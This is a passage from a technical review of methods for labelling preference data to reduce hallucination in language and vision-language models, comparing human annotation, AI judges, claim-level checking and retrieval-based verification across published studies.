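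Sorting the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest gives a falling curve with two sharp bends. Above the upper bend, nearly all labels are right. Suppose the gap at that bend is 4. A pair with a gap below −4 contradicts its label as strongly as pairs above the bend support theirs, so the researchers swap its label without human review. Human review starts with the remaining pairs closest to −4, where errors are common but a swap would be risky.

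The training set for the next round contains the AI labels from the upper part of the curve and four copies of each human label, so that the few corrections still influence training. The researchers leave a wide margin above the lower bend to keep doubtful labels out, and narrow it in later rounds as the data gets cleaner. They then train a new reward model, sort the pairs again and send another batch to people. These rounds use a random quarter of the data, and each uses human labels for 1% of the full dataset. The last reward model then labels the full dataset.

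The researchers tested the method on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels for 6% of the first set, about 9,700 pairs, raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, human labels for 7%, about 6,500 pairs, raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Models trained with DPO on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained on all the human labels. On Anthropic's data, they beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons. The figure was 55.7% with full human labels, 52.5% when people labeled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone.

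Finding the right pairs was not enough. Without the repeated human labels and the margin, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Labeling the same percentage of pairs by hand may also not work for small datasets. When the researchers used an eighth of the data instead of a quarter, the reward model had too little variety to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising sooner. An eighth of either dataset is still more than 10,000 pairs, so a developer who wants 10,000 hallucination pairs can't expect 600 human labels to be enough.

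The human labels in these experiments were also unusually clean. Xu and colleagues collected no new labels. They trained a reward model on all the existing labels in each dataset, reversed every label that didn't match its predictions (25% in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in the other), and treated the result as the truth. This was reasonable because both datasets contain many errors and DPO worked better with the reversed labels. But it means that the "human" labels in the experiment always matched the predictions of a reward model trained on all the data. Real labellers make mistakes, probably most often on the hard pairs that this method sends them.

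The method has a more basic problem with hallucinations, because it finds a wrong label when the label clashes with a pattern in the text of the other pairs, and many facts follow no pattern. If GPT-4o prefers the biography that has Varga moving to Lisbon in 1950, a reward model could not learn from the other biographies that the year was 1956. Consistent mistakes are no easier to find. If the judge regularly prefers confident answers with specific dates, the reward model will learn that preference, and the wrong labels will appear at the top of the curve, among those rated most trustworthy. For this reason, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. The approach seems better suited to errors that follow a pattern, such as a vision-language model adding a person to every street scene.

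*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a way to decide who should label a pair before anyone has labelled it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) first built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 pairs labelled by both crowd workers and GPT-4. They then assembled many versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of human labels and GPT-4's labels for the rest, and trained a reward model on each version. For every version, they counted how many of the human-labelled pairs had certain traits, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. They fitted a regression with squared terms to predict from these counts the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They could then use the regression to compare many more mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

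The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat the version that used them for every pair. People helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. One possible reason is that GPT-4 can handle simple pairs by itself, while very complex ones are as hard for people as for the model. Similarly, people may help most on factual claims that an AI judge rates as doubtful but a person can settle with a short search. To learn from data which claims need human labels, though, a developer would need thousands of hallucination pairs labeled by both people and AI. The developer would therefore have to pay for human labels on that whole set before saving money on later ones.

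### Choosing which answers to compare

If a developer has many candidate answers to each prompt, people need to see only the two that will teach the model most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, then used a group of small reward models to score every answer. The average of their scores estimates the answer's quality, and the spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. Together these give each answer a range of plausible scores. The system picks two answers, a judge decides which is better, and the reward models are trained on the result before the next batch.

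The researchers propose two rules for picking the pair. The first, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each answer from its range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. The second, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers whose scores could differ most. If answer P plausibly scores between 6 and 8, Q between 3 and 9 and R between 1 and 2, DeltaUCB compares Q with R, which could differ by as much as 8 points.

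Both rules favor pairs with a big difference in quality, which mattered more than finding good answers or reducing uncertainty. An 8-billion-parameter model did better after DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than on 60,000 chosen randomly. With the full set of prompts, the sampling rule raised the average over four benchmarks by 12.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random choice. Older rules that favor the best answers or the most uncertain comparison raised it by about 2 points. The savings were much smaller for a separate reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs.

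A large language model, not a person, labelled these pairs by scoring each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The results are therefore evidence about which pairs are worth labelling, but they do not show how the rules would work with human labellers, who make different mistakes. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the only one of the benchmarks that comes close to measuring hallucination. Scores on it rose from 46.8% to 61.1% with pairs chosen by the sampling rule, and to 52.4% with pairs chosen at random.

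One of the comparison methods needs no human labels. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. With DPO, this method gained 13.7 points on average, slightly more than either of the new rules. It did much worse at training reward models and with two alternatives to DPO, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Still, when a large difference in quality matters most, a developer may not need to pay people to pick the better answer.

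This advice is almost the opposite of Yu and colleagues'. They wanted pairs that are identical except for the false words, while Melikidze and colleagues looked for answers as far apart as possible, often by different models with different styles. Both findings can be right because many of the differences between a strong and a weak answer are worth learning when the aim is a better answer overall, but most are bias or noise when the aim is to remove false statements. A good answer from a large model is also likely to contain facts that a smaller model never learned. To reduce hallucination, it is therefore probably better to choose pairs by the gap in the number of false claims than by the gap in general quality. No one can measure that gap in false claims cheaply without a labeller that already recognises them.

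### Spreading checked labels over a large pool

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to clean up existing data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most of them labeled by AI models, and had fewer than 20 trained annotators check a small part.

In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-checked ones. For each test pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one. A panel of AI models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Each human label thus influenced many AI labels, mostly in areas where the reward model was weak.

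To cover the remaining millions of pairs, they trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the AI panel. This left 26 million pairs. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

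The researchers report fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months would give closer to 100,000. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, 100,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $70,000. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size.

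The most direct evidence for fewer and better human labels comes from Liu and colleagues, who also ran the eight rounds without any human guidance. Average scores reached 74.5%, compared with 83.0% with guidance. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants, and had to run a search whenever a label depended on a fact. For hallucination labels, where the evidence is often outside the answer, this suggests that spending money on better tools for labellers may help more than spending it on more labels.

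The new reward model scored 84.6% in the factuality category of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 69.9% for the group's earlier model of the same size. Liu and colleagues credit the size and richness of the data, so the human labels may explain only part of the improvement. They also used the reward model to train language models, but measured general quality rather than hallucination.

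Their results also limit the case for human labels. They could not afford to run the newest reasoning models over the whole pool, so the gap between 74.5% and 83.0% partly reflects the AI judges they used. When the whole panel of AI models judged the benchmarks directly, it beat their best reward model on the two that test objective correctness, by 89.6% to 87.2% and by 87.8% to 83.4%. The reward model did better on the other five, but most of those depend more on taste, whereas whether a claim is false is usually an objective question.

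## The case for letting AI judges write the labels

Researchers who favour AI judges would have a model label every pair and use people only for spot checks. The simplest judges rely on knowledge from training or on the image in the prompt, without looking anything up. They can label a model's latest answers within a day, so developers don't have to train on outdated labels. Whether the labels are good enough depends heavily on the task researchers give the judge.

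### Judging whole answers

Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 a Reddit post and two summaries of it. The prompt began with instructions and ended with text such as "Preferred Response=", which leads the model to write "1" or "2". They used the probability of each digit, which also indicates how sure the model is, rather than the digit itself.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second. To cancel this out, the researchers ask twice and average:

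$$p_A=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{AB}(1)}{P_{AB}(1)+P_{AB}(2)}+\frac{P_{BA}(2)}{P_{BA}(1)+P_{BA}(2)}\right]$$

Here $P_{AB}(1)$ is the probability that the judge writes "1" when answer A comes first, and $P_{BA}(2)$ is the probability that it writes "2" when B comes first, so both fractions measure support for A. If A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.55. The reward model learns from that number, so a pair has little influence when the judge can't decide between the answers.

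The size of the judge mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Detailed instructions and a request to reason before deciding raised agreement with human preferences from 76.1% to 78.0%, while the smallest PaLM 2 model reached 62.7% with the same prompt. The dataset's human labellers agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning on AI labels to the starting model's in 71% of comparisons, against 73% for a model trained on human labels. Part of both gains came from longer summaries, and controlling for length lowers the estimates to 59% and 61%.

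These labels cover overall quality, so a false statement is only one of many reasons to reject a summary. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for separate scores from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Truthfulness means agreeing with the prompt and with known facts, while honesty means admitting uncertainty. GPT-4 scored four answers together, which helped it apply the same standard to each, and gave a reason for every score. About 64,000 prompts produced 340,025 pairs.

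A reward model trained on the separate scores did better than one trained on a single overall score on one of four human-labelled test sets, 65.2% to 62.0%, and about as well on the other three. The narrower questions may have helped, but the difference may also be because GPT-4 gave each overall score without seeing other answers for comparison.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same design to images. GPT-4V scored answers from a pool of 12 models for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image. The dataset covers 82,400 prompts and 399,400 pairs. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

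That is encouraging for general preferences, but the labels are an imprecise way to reduce hallucination. The preferred answer is the one with the higher average score across helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. An answer that scores 5, 3 and 5 averages 4.33 and beats one that scores 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4, so the pair trains the model towards the less faithful answer.

GPT-4V also misreads images. One prompt asked whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the human annotators agreed that there was, but GPT-4V scored the answer that correctly located the clock 1 out of 5 for faithfulness and preferred the answer that said there was no clock. Training on that pair teaches a model to favor the wrong answer.

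### One question per claim

Smaller open models do worse still when they have to judge whole answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had the open model LLaVA-NeXT 34B give each answer an overall score and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the resulting pairs. The share of its image descriptions that mentioned a false object barely moved, from 54.5% to 53.1%. Several of the same researchers had collected the human corrections for RLHF-V. This time they kept the open judge and gave it easier questions:

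1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings and different random seeds. The answers share a style and differ mostly in content.
2. A small language model splits each answer into atomic claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns every claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The judge gets the image and one question at a time. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
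5. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt, and drop pairs whose preferred answer is too short until preferred and rejected answers differ by less than a word on average.
6. They train the model with DPO, have the updated model answer the next 4,000 prompts, and repeat the process for four rounds in total.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat, alone at a bus stop with a suitcase. The model describes it three times.

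| Description | Questions the judge answers with "no" | Rejected claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "A woman in a red coat waits at a bus stop with a suitcase. A dog lies at her feet." | Does a dog lie at her feet? | 1 |
| 2. "A woman in a red coat waits at a bus stop. A suitcase stands beside her on the pavement." | None | 0 |
| 3. "A woman in a red coat and a man wait at a bus stop with their dog." | Is a man waiting at the bus stop? Do they have a dog? | 2 |

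Description 2 beats both others, and description 1 beats description 3. If the judge mistakes the suitcase for a dog, descriptions 1 and 2 tie and that pair is dropped, but both still beat description 3 because of the invented man. The developer loses a useful pair, but no label is reversed. If the judge also wrongly rejected the suitcase, the damage would be greater, because descriptions 2 and 3 would then tie with one rejected claim each.

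Human reviewers agreed with 96.7% of the labels made claim by claim and 66.7% of those made from overall scores. This measure is generous because it counts a pair as agreement unless the reviewer thinks the rejected answer is better, so guessing would score more than 50%. The samples may also have been small, since all the agreement rates for variants of the method are multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be with 30 pairs. Still, the claim-by-claim labels also worked better in training. They reduced the share of descriptions with false objects to 20.6%, compared with 53.1% when the same judge scored whole answers.

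The researchers also tried scoring each answer by the share of its claims that the judge rejected. An answer with two false claims out of ten then scores better than an answer with one out of four, despite having more errors. Agreement with people was 83.3% under this method, and the model trained with shares mentioned false objects about twice as often as the model trained with counts. As with FActScore, however, a model can still improve its score by making fewer claims, and balancing the number of words does not prevent that.

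After all four rounds, 10.5% of LLaVA 1.5's image descriptions mentioned a false object. On the 146 mixed prompts from the RLHF-V experiments, people found a hallucination of any kind in 44.5% of the model's answers, down from 67.1%. The rate was 55.5% for RLHF-V, a larger model, and 45.9% for GPT-4V. The improvement on hallucinations of every kind is smaller than the improvement on false objects, but it is the better guide to what a user would notice, because false objects are only one kind of error.

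### Models that label their own answers

UltraFeedback and VLFeedback depend on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so a developer who copies them has to pay a competitor and rely on a model it can't inspect. The developer of the strongest model also has no stronger judge to use. Yu and colleagues tested that situation by using one open model, OmniLMM 12B, as both the writer and the judge. The share of its descriptions that included false objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and the share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

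Lee and colleagues found something similar in text. Instead of training a reward model, which can go stale, they had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. In their test on helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the starting model, and people preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 66% of comparisons.

A model can improve this way because it can get a detail wrong in a description yet answer correctly when asked about that detail directly. It may add a dog to a street scene because dogs often appear in such descriptions, yet answer "no" when asked only whether there is a dog. Sampling several answers also helps, since the judge can compare them when a false detail appears in only some. Neither method helps with an error that the model makes in every answer and repeats when asked about it.

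Labeling without an outside judge still takes considerable computing time. Collecting the 12-billion-parameter model's labels took 50 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with eight hours for training on them. Some later methods try to avoid relying on extra models at all. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) takes its feedback from the model being trained, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) adds typical hallucinations to an answer to create the rejected version, so no judge has to compare the two.

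### Detecting errors and rewriting them

An AI judge that can find a false sentence can also produce feedback for another model to use in correcting it. Xiao and colleagues first used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to check answers sentence by sentence. For each error, the models recorded its type (object, attribute or relationship), an explanation and a severity rating. For image descriptions, GPT-4 received existing labels of the objects in the picture, which should have made it more reliable than a judge with only the image. The researchers trained their detector on these records.

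The detector then checks new answers and passes its findings to LLaVA-1.5, which rewrites the false sentences. The rewritten answer is labeled as preferred and the original as rejected. This automates the corrections that humans make in RLHF-V.

Severity runs from 1 for a minor detail, through 2 for a noticeable error, to 3 for an error that changes what a reader would think the image shows. The method, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), averages these ratings over all the sentences in an answer, counting correct sentences as 0, and puts the average $S$ into the DPO loss:

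$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

If a five-sentence description invents a person (scored 3) and gets a colour wrong (scored 1), $S$ is 4/5, or 0.8. If only the colour is wrong, $S$ is 0.2. Setting $S$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, so in both cases the loss penalises the rejected answer less than DPO would, and much less when the error is trivial. As a side effect, the shared text before the first correction no longer cancels out as it does in ordinary DPO. With $S$ at 0.2, four-fifths of that text's contribution remains, so training also makes the text more likely.

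The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing false objects fell from 46.3% to 5.3%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 6.7%, so the severity weighting added little. As with RLHF-V's weighted loss, knowing where the errors were helped much more than adjusting the formula. The share was 42.1% when the rewriting model had to find the errors by itself, and 17.0% when GPT-4V's overall judgments replaced sentence-level ones.

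A newer experiment with the same kind of data produced a much smaller improvement. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one pass over the 8,386 pairs that Xiao's group had released. The share of descriptions with false objects fell from 53.0% to 38.0% with HSA-DPO and to 37.7% with ordinary DPO. They trained each version only once, so the small difference between the two methods isn't meaningful, and their test setup may not match the original. But the drop was about 15 points, compared with 41 in the first paper, which suggests that the earlier result depended heavily on the training setup as well as the labels.

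### Whether more AI labels help

Cheap labels are most useful if a model keeps improving as the dataset grows. Xiao and colleagues found that the hallucination rate fell rapidly and consistently with more pairs, and that their model overtook GPT-4V at 8,000. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on different fractions of VLFeedback, its scores hardly changed until the fraction passed a fifth, or about 80,000 pairs. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of general vision-language ability, was 45.7 before this training, 45.1 with a fifth of the data and 49.9 with the full set.

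VLFeedback's curve measures general ability, while HSA-DPO's measures false objects. The pairs behind them are also very different. Xiao's group corrected specific false sentences, while a VLFeedback pair often compares answers from two unrelated models that differ in style, length and much else. Tens of thousands of extra pairs can make up for that. With equal amounts of data, training on RLAIF-V's pairs left false objects in 20.6% of descriptions, compared with 37.9% for VLFeedback's, although VLFeedback used the stronger judge, GPT-4V.

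Comparisons with human labels are mixed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections and separately on 1,400 of their own AI-labelled pairs. The human corrections reduced hallucination but hurt the model's reasoning about images and its MM-Vet score. Li and colleagues attribute these declines to the narrow scope of the human data. The AI-labelled pairs improved perception and MM-Vet but left hallucination about the same, so the human set was still the better choice for reducing false statements alone. However, 1,400 pairs is far below the amount at which VLFeedback began to work.

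RLAIF-V reduced hallucination much more than the same human data did. With identical prompts, false objects remained in 28.5% of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions after training on the human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on the open judge's labels. This does not show that the judge is more accurate than people, because the human corrections fix other models' answers, whereas the AI labels compare the model's own. When Yu and colleagues kept their method but replaced the preferred answers with the human-written corrections, the figure rose to 25.7%, even though they considered the human text more accurate. That fits the evidence that DPO struggles with answers the model would rarely write. A fair test would pay people to label LLaVA 1.5's own answers, which this experiment did not do.

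AI labels have the advantage here because a developer can afford to make new ones for every model. They have also become cheaper. A GPT-4 label cost six cents in 2023 and a GPT-5.2 label cost a tenth of a cent in 2026, although the tasks were too different to calculate a rate of decline. Lower prices matter most for claim-by-claim judging, which requires a verdict on every claim. Ten thousand pairs of answers with 34 claims per answer need 680,000 verdicts, which would cost about $41,000 at six cents each and $680 at a tenth of a cent.

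Combining the two kinds of label can also help. Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's data reduced hallucination further, but for summaries, Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to human ones. Researchers continue to use both sources. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains on RLHF-V and RLAIF-V data, and applies its method to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the older LLaVA models.

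### Judges that favour their own answers

GPT-4V scored answers from 12 models for VLFeedback, including its own. It gave its own answers an average of 4.60 for faithfulness to the image, while no other model averaged more than 3.58. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect a bias towards its own style. But on the 146 prompts that people checked, GPT-4V also hallucinated much less often than LLaVA 1.5 7B or Qwen-VL-Chat, which hallucinated in 61.0% of answers. Some of its lead was therefore deserved, though we can't tell from these figures how much.

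One experiment shows that the scores reflect more than a preference for GPT-4V. The researchers built a second dataset in which GPT-4V's answer always won. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on this dataset lowered its perception score on MME, another general benchmark, from 1,439 to 1,210, while training on the real scores raised it to 1,540.

Developers can also avoid the problem by having the judge compare two answers from the same model, as RLAIF-V does. The judge then can't favour its own answer over another model's. If that model is also the judge, it may still accept its own false claims too readily, but it would do so in both answers.

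### Long answers and missing objects

Judges tend to reward detail, whether or not it is accurate. In one VLFeedback pair, GPT-4V preferred a long, rambling description of two cows over one short sentence. The long answer wrongly called the photograph black and white, and all the human annotators thought it contained hallucinations. GPT-4V identified the colour mistake but still gave the answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Length alone does not explain VLFeedback's labels, however, because training on a dataset in which the longest answer was always preferred lowered the MME perception score to 1,334.

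RLAIF-V's length balancing addresses this bias, but not the incentive to claim less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested the released 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model on 500 photographs. Its descriptions were slightly longer than the original LLaVA 1.5's (93 words against 90), but named fewer kinds of object (an average of 2.2 against 3.2). The share of object mentions that were false fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, but the model also named fewer of the objects in the images, 68.4% instead of 80.5%.

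To test how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model end its answers earlier by raising the score of the token that ends an answer. When it named the same share of objects as the RLAIF-V model, about 7.7% of its object mentions were false. Stopping answers early reproduced 61% of the improvement without any preference data, and 58% on a second set of 500 photographs. The remaining 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points are a gain in accuracy at equal coverage. On AMBER, a benchmark where RLAIF-V's coverage had barely dropped, stopping answers early reproduced only 20% of the improvement.

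Longer descriptions from RLAIF-V and two models trained with other methods recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already named. Those other methods also reduced coverage, so RLAIF-V's way of counting claims can't be the only cause. Lee recovered more with a simple fix, which took objects the original model had named with high confidence and added them to the RLAIF-V model's descriptions. Coverage returned to within a point of the original model's, and the share of distinct objects that were false stayed 5.2 points below the original model's.

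### Mistakes that judges pass on

A judge hallucinates too, and a model trained on its labels could inherit its errors, but at least for images, the trained model can hallucinate less than its judge. LLaVA-NeXT, the judge for the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model, hallucinated in 53.4% of its answers to the 146 prompts, compared with 44.5% for the model trained on its labels. Judging a single claim is easier than writing a whole answer without mistakes, so a judge's labels can be more accurate than its own answers.

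A judge's consistent errors are harder to remove, and asking it again does not help much. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning from the same judge and averaged its verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They warn that training can amplify a judge's biases and recommend labels from trained human experts in fields such as medicine and law.

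A second judge might catch some of the errors, but its verdicts depend on the prompt. Alqahtani and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini review the released HSA-DPO pairs and kept every pair that at least one of them approved. The judges rejected 568 of the 8,386 pairs, but 1,254 when the prompt included two worked examples. Another model then repaired the rejected pairs where it could. After training on the data from the first prompt, 36.0% of descriptions contained false objects, compared with 40.3% for the prompt with examples and 38.0% for the unreviewed pairs. People did not check the rejections, so we don't know which set of verdicts was more accurate.

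Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where the judge can check each claim against the image itself. For claims about the world, the judge may lack the facts it needs. If it has never learned when Elna Varga moved to Lisbon, splitting her biography into claims lets us ask clearly whether she moved in 1950, but the judge still can't answer, and its "yes" or "no" will reflect what sounds plausible.

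## The case for checking claims against documents automatically

Some researchers want hallucination labels to come from text that a program retrieves, not from what a crowd worker or a model believes. A language model still does the reading, but comparing a claim with a passage is easier than recalling the fact. For example, a model that never learned when Elna Varga moved to Lisbon can check the date against her encyclopedia entry. Freelancers did this kind of checking for $4 per biography, but it needs no people if the documents cover the claim.

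### Ranking answers by their support in Wikipedia

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to measure models. Tian and colleagues turned it into a source of training labels with a method they call FactTune:

1. A model writes several short answers to each prompt.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
3. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, decides whether Wikipedia supports each claim. The answer's score is the share of supported claims.
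4. A program turns the scores into preference pairs between all the answers to a prompt.
5. The researchers train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies of each of 296 people give up to 13,320 preference pairs. A second dataset has six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions, which gives up to 13,500 pairs. The trained model answers from memory, so it doesn't need documents when it answers questions.

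The study also tests a version without documents, to see how much they matter. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and a small Llama model answers it 20 times. A program groups the matching answers, and the claim's score is the share in the largest group. A full response's score is the average over its claims. The questions have to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "basketball" as well as "cello", which would lower the claim's score even if the model consistently answers "cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

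Suppose a model has written the two earlier biographies of Varga and a third, answer C: "Elna Varga was a botanist, born in Szeged in 1921, who moved to Lisbon in 1950."

| Claim | Found in | Encyclopedia | Most common answer in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Szeged | A, B, C | Supported | Szeged (18) |
| Born in 1921 | A, C | Supported | 1921 (12) |
| Trained as a chemist | A | Not supported | Botanist (14) |
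| Was a botanist | B, C | Supported | Botanist (14) |
| Moved to Lisbon | A, B, C | Supported | Lisbon (16) |
| Moved in 1950 | A, B, C | Not supported | 1950 (16) |
| Described two species of moss | A | Supported | Two (6) |

The encyclopedia supports 67% of A's claims, 75% of B's and 80% of C's, so C ranks first, B second and A third. The confidence scores are 0.68 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.76 for C, which puts B first. C ranks below B only because it includes the birth year, which is correct but has a low confidence score. The false claim that Varga trained as a chemist still scores 0.70, because the score measures how often the model gives its most common answer, even when that answer contradicts the claim.

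The results for Llama-2 7B show a similar difference:

| Model | True and false claims per biography | Biography claims correct | True and false claims per medical answer | Medical claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Llama-2 with supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
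| FactTune with confidence scores | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |

The version trained with Wikipedia had an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. For the version trained with confidence scores, the reductions were 39% and 19%. On biographies, the two versions made about the same number of false claims, but the Wikipedia version made 50% more true ones. The documents helped mainly by preserving true statements that the model was unsure of.

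The comparison with Llama-2-Chat favors FactTune, because Tian and colleagues trained FactTune on exactly these two kinds of prompt, while Llama-2-Chat's developers trained it for general conversation. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia version of FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, the error rate fell by a third on biographies and by an eighth on medical questions.

FActScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the model might have learned the scorer's quirks. To test this, the researchers paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the false facts. By their count, FactTune raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. FActScore showed a similar gain on biographies (25 points against 26) but a much larger one on medical questions (27 against 18), so it may overstate the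 improvement there. The answers also became plainer, and GPT-4 rated most of them less conversational than before.

### Labels for single sentences

FactTune checks every claim but then reduces the verdicts to one preference between whole answers. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) keeps more of the detail by using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Since KTO doesn't need pairs, it can also learn from labels on single sentences.

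For each claim, GPT-3.5 writes a search query, reads the Wikipedia passages it returns and decides whether they support the claim. A sentence counts as good only if they support all its claims. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $s_{<i}$ is the text before it and good and bad sentences have equal weight, the sentence's loss is

$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta_f(r_i-z_0)\big) & \text{if the sentence is good}\\[2pt] 1-\sigma\big(\beta_f(z_0-r_i)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}\qquad r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

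Here $z_0$ is the model's average drift from its starting point, and $\beta_f$ sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in the sentence's probability. Training makes good sentences more likely and bad ones less likely, given the preceding text.

Huang and Chen also label whole answers, using a score that rewards quantity as well as accuracy. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the documents support $S$ of them, then

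$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision, and $R_K$ measures how close the answer comes to $K$ supported claims, with $K$ set to 100. An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.53. An answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.04, so a model can't get a high score by making very few claims.

After three rounds of training, each with newly written and labelled answers, the score of the small open model Gemma-2B rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Most of that gain came from longer answers. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the average number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. These averages imply about 15 unsupported claims (false or unverified) per answer before training and 28 after. The improvement was more useful in Llama-3 8B, which already wrote long answers. Its precision rose from 71.9%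 to 78.5%, and by the same calculation its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

After one round of training, Gemma-2B's precision was 78.4% with the sentence labels and 73.3% without them. Training for longer on the same answers made results worse, which Huang and Chen attribute to the labels becoming outdated.

### A reward for each new answer

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels by scoring each answer as the model produces it. The check has to be fast because training pauses for it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) made it fast by testing the whole answer for contradictions with the documents in a single check. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 1 if there is no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

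The researchers did the web searching in advance. From logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models, they selected prompts whose answers contained checkable facts. They used the logged answer to each prompt as a search query, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, the model answers each prompt eight times. A keyword search picks the eight saved passages closest to each answer, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, checks the answer against them for contradictions.

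The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

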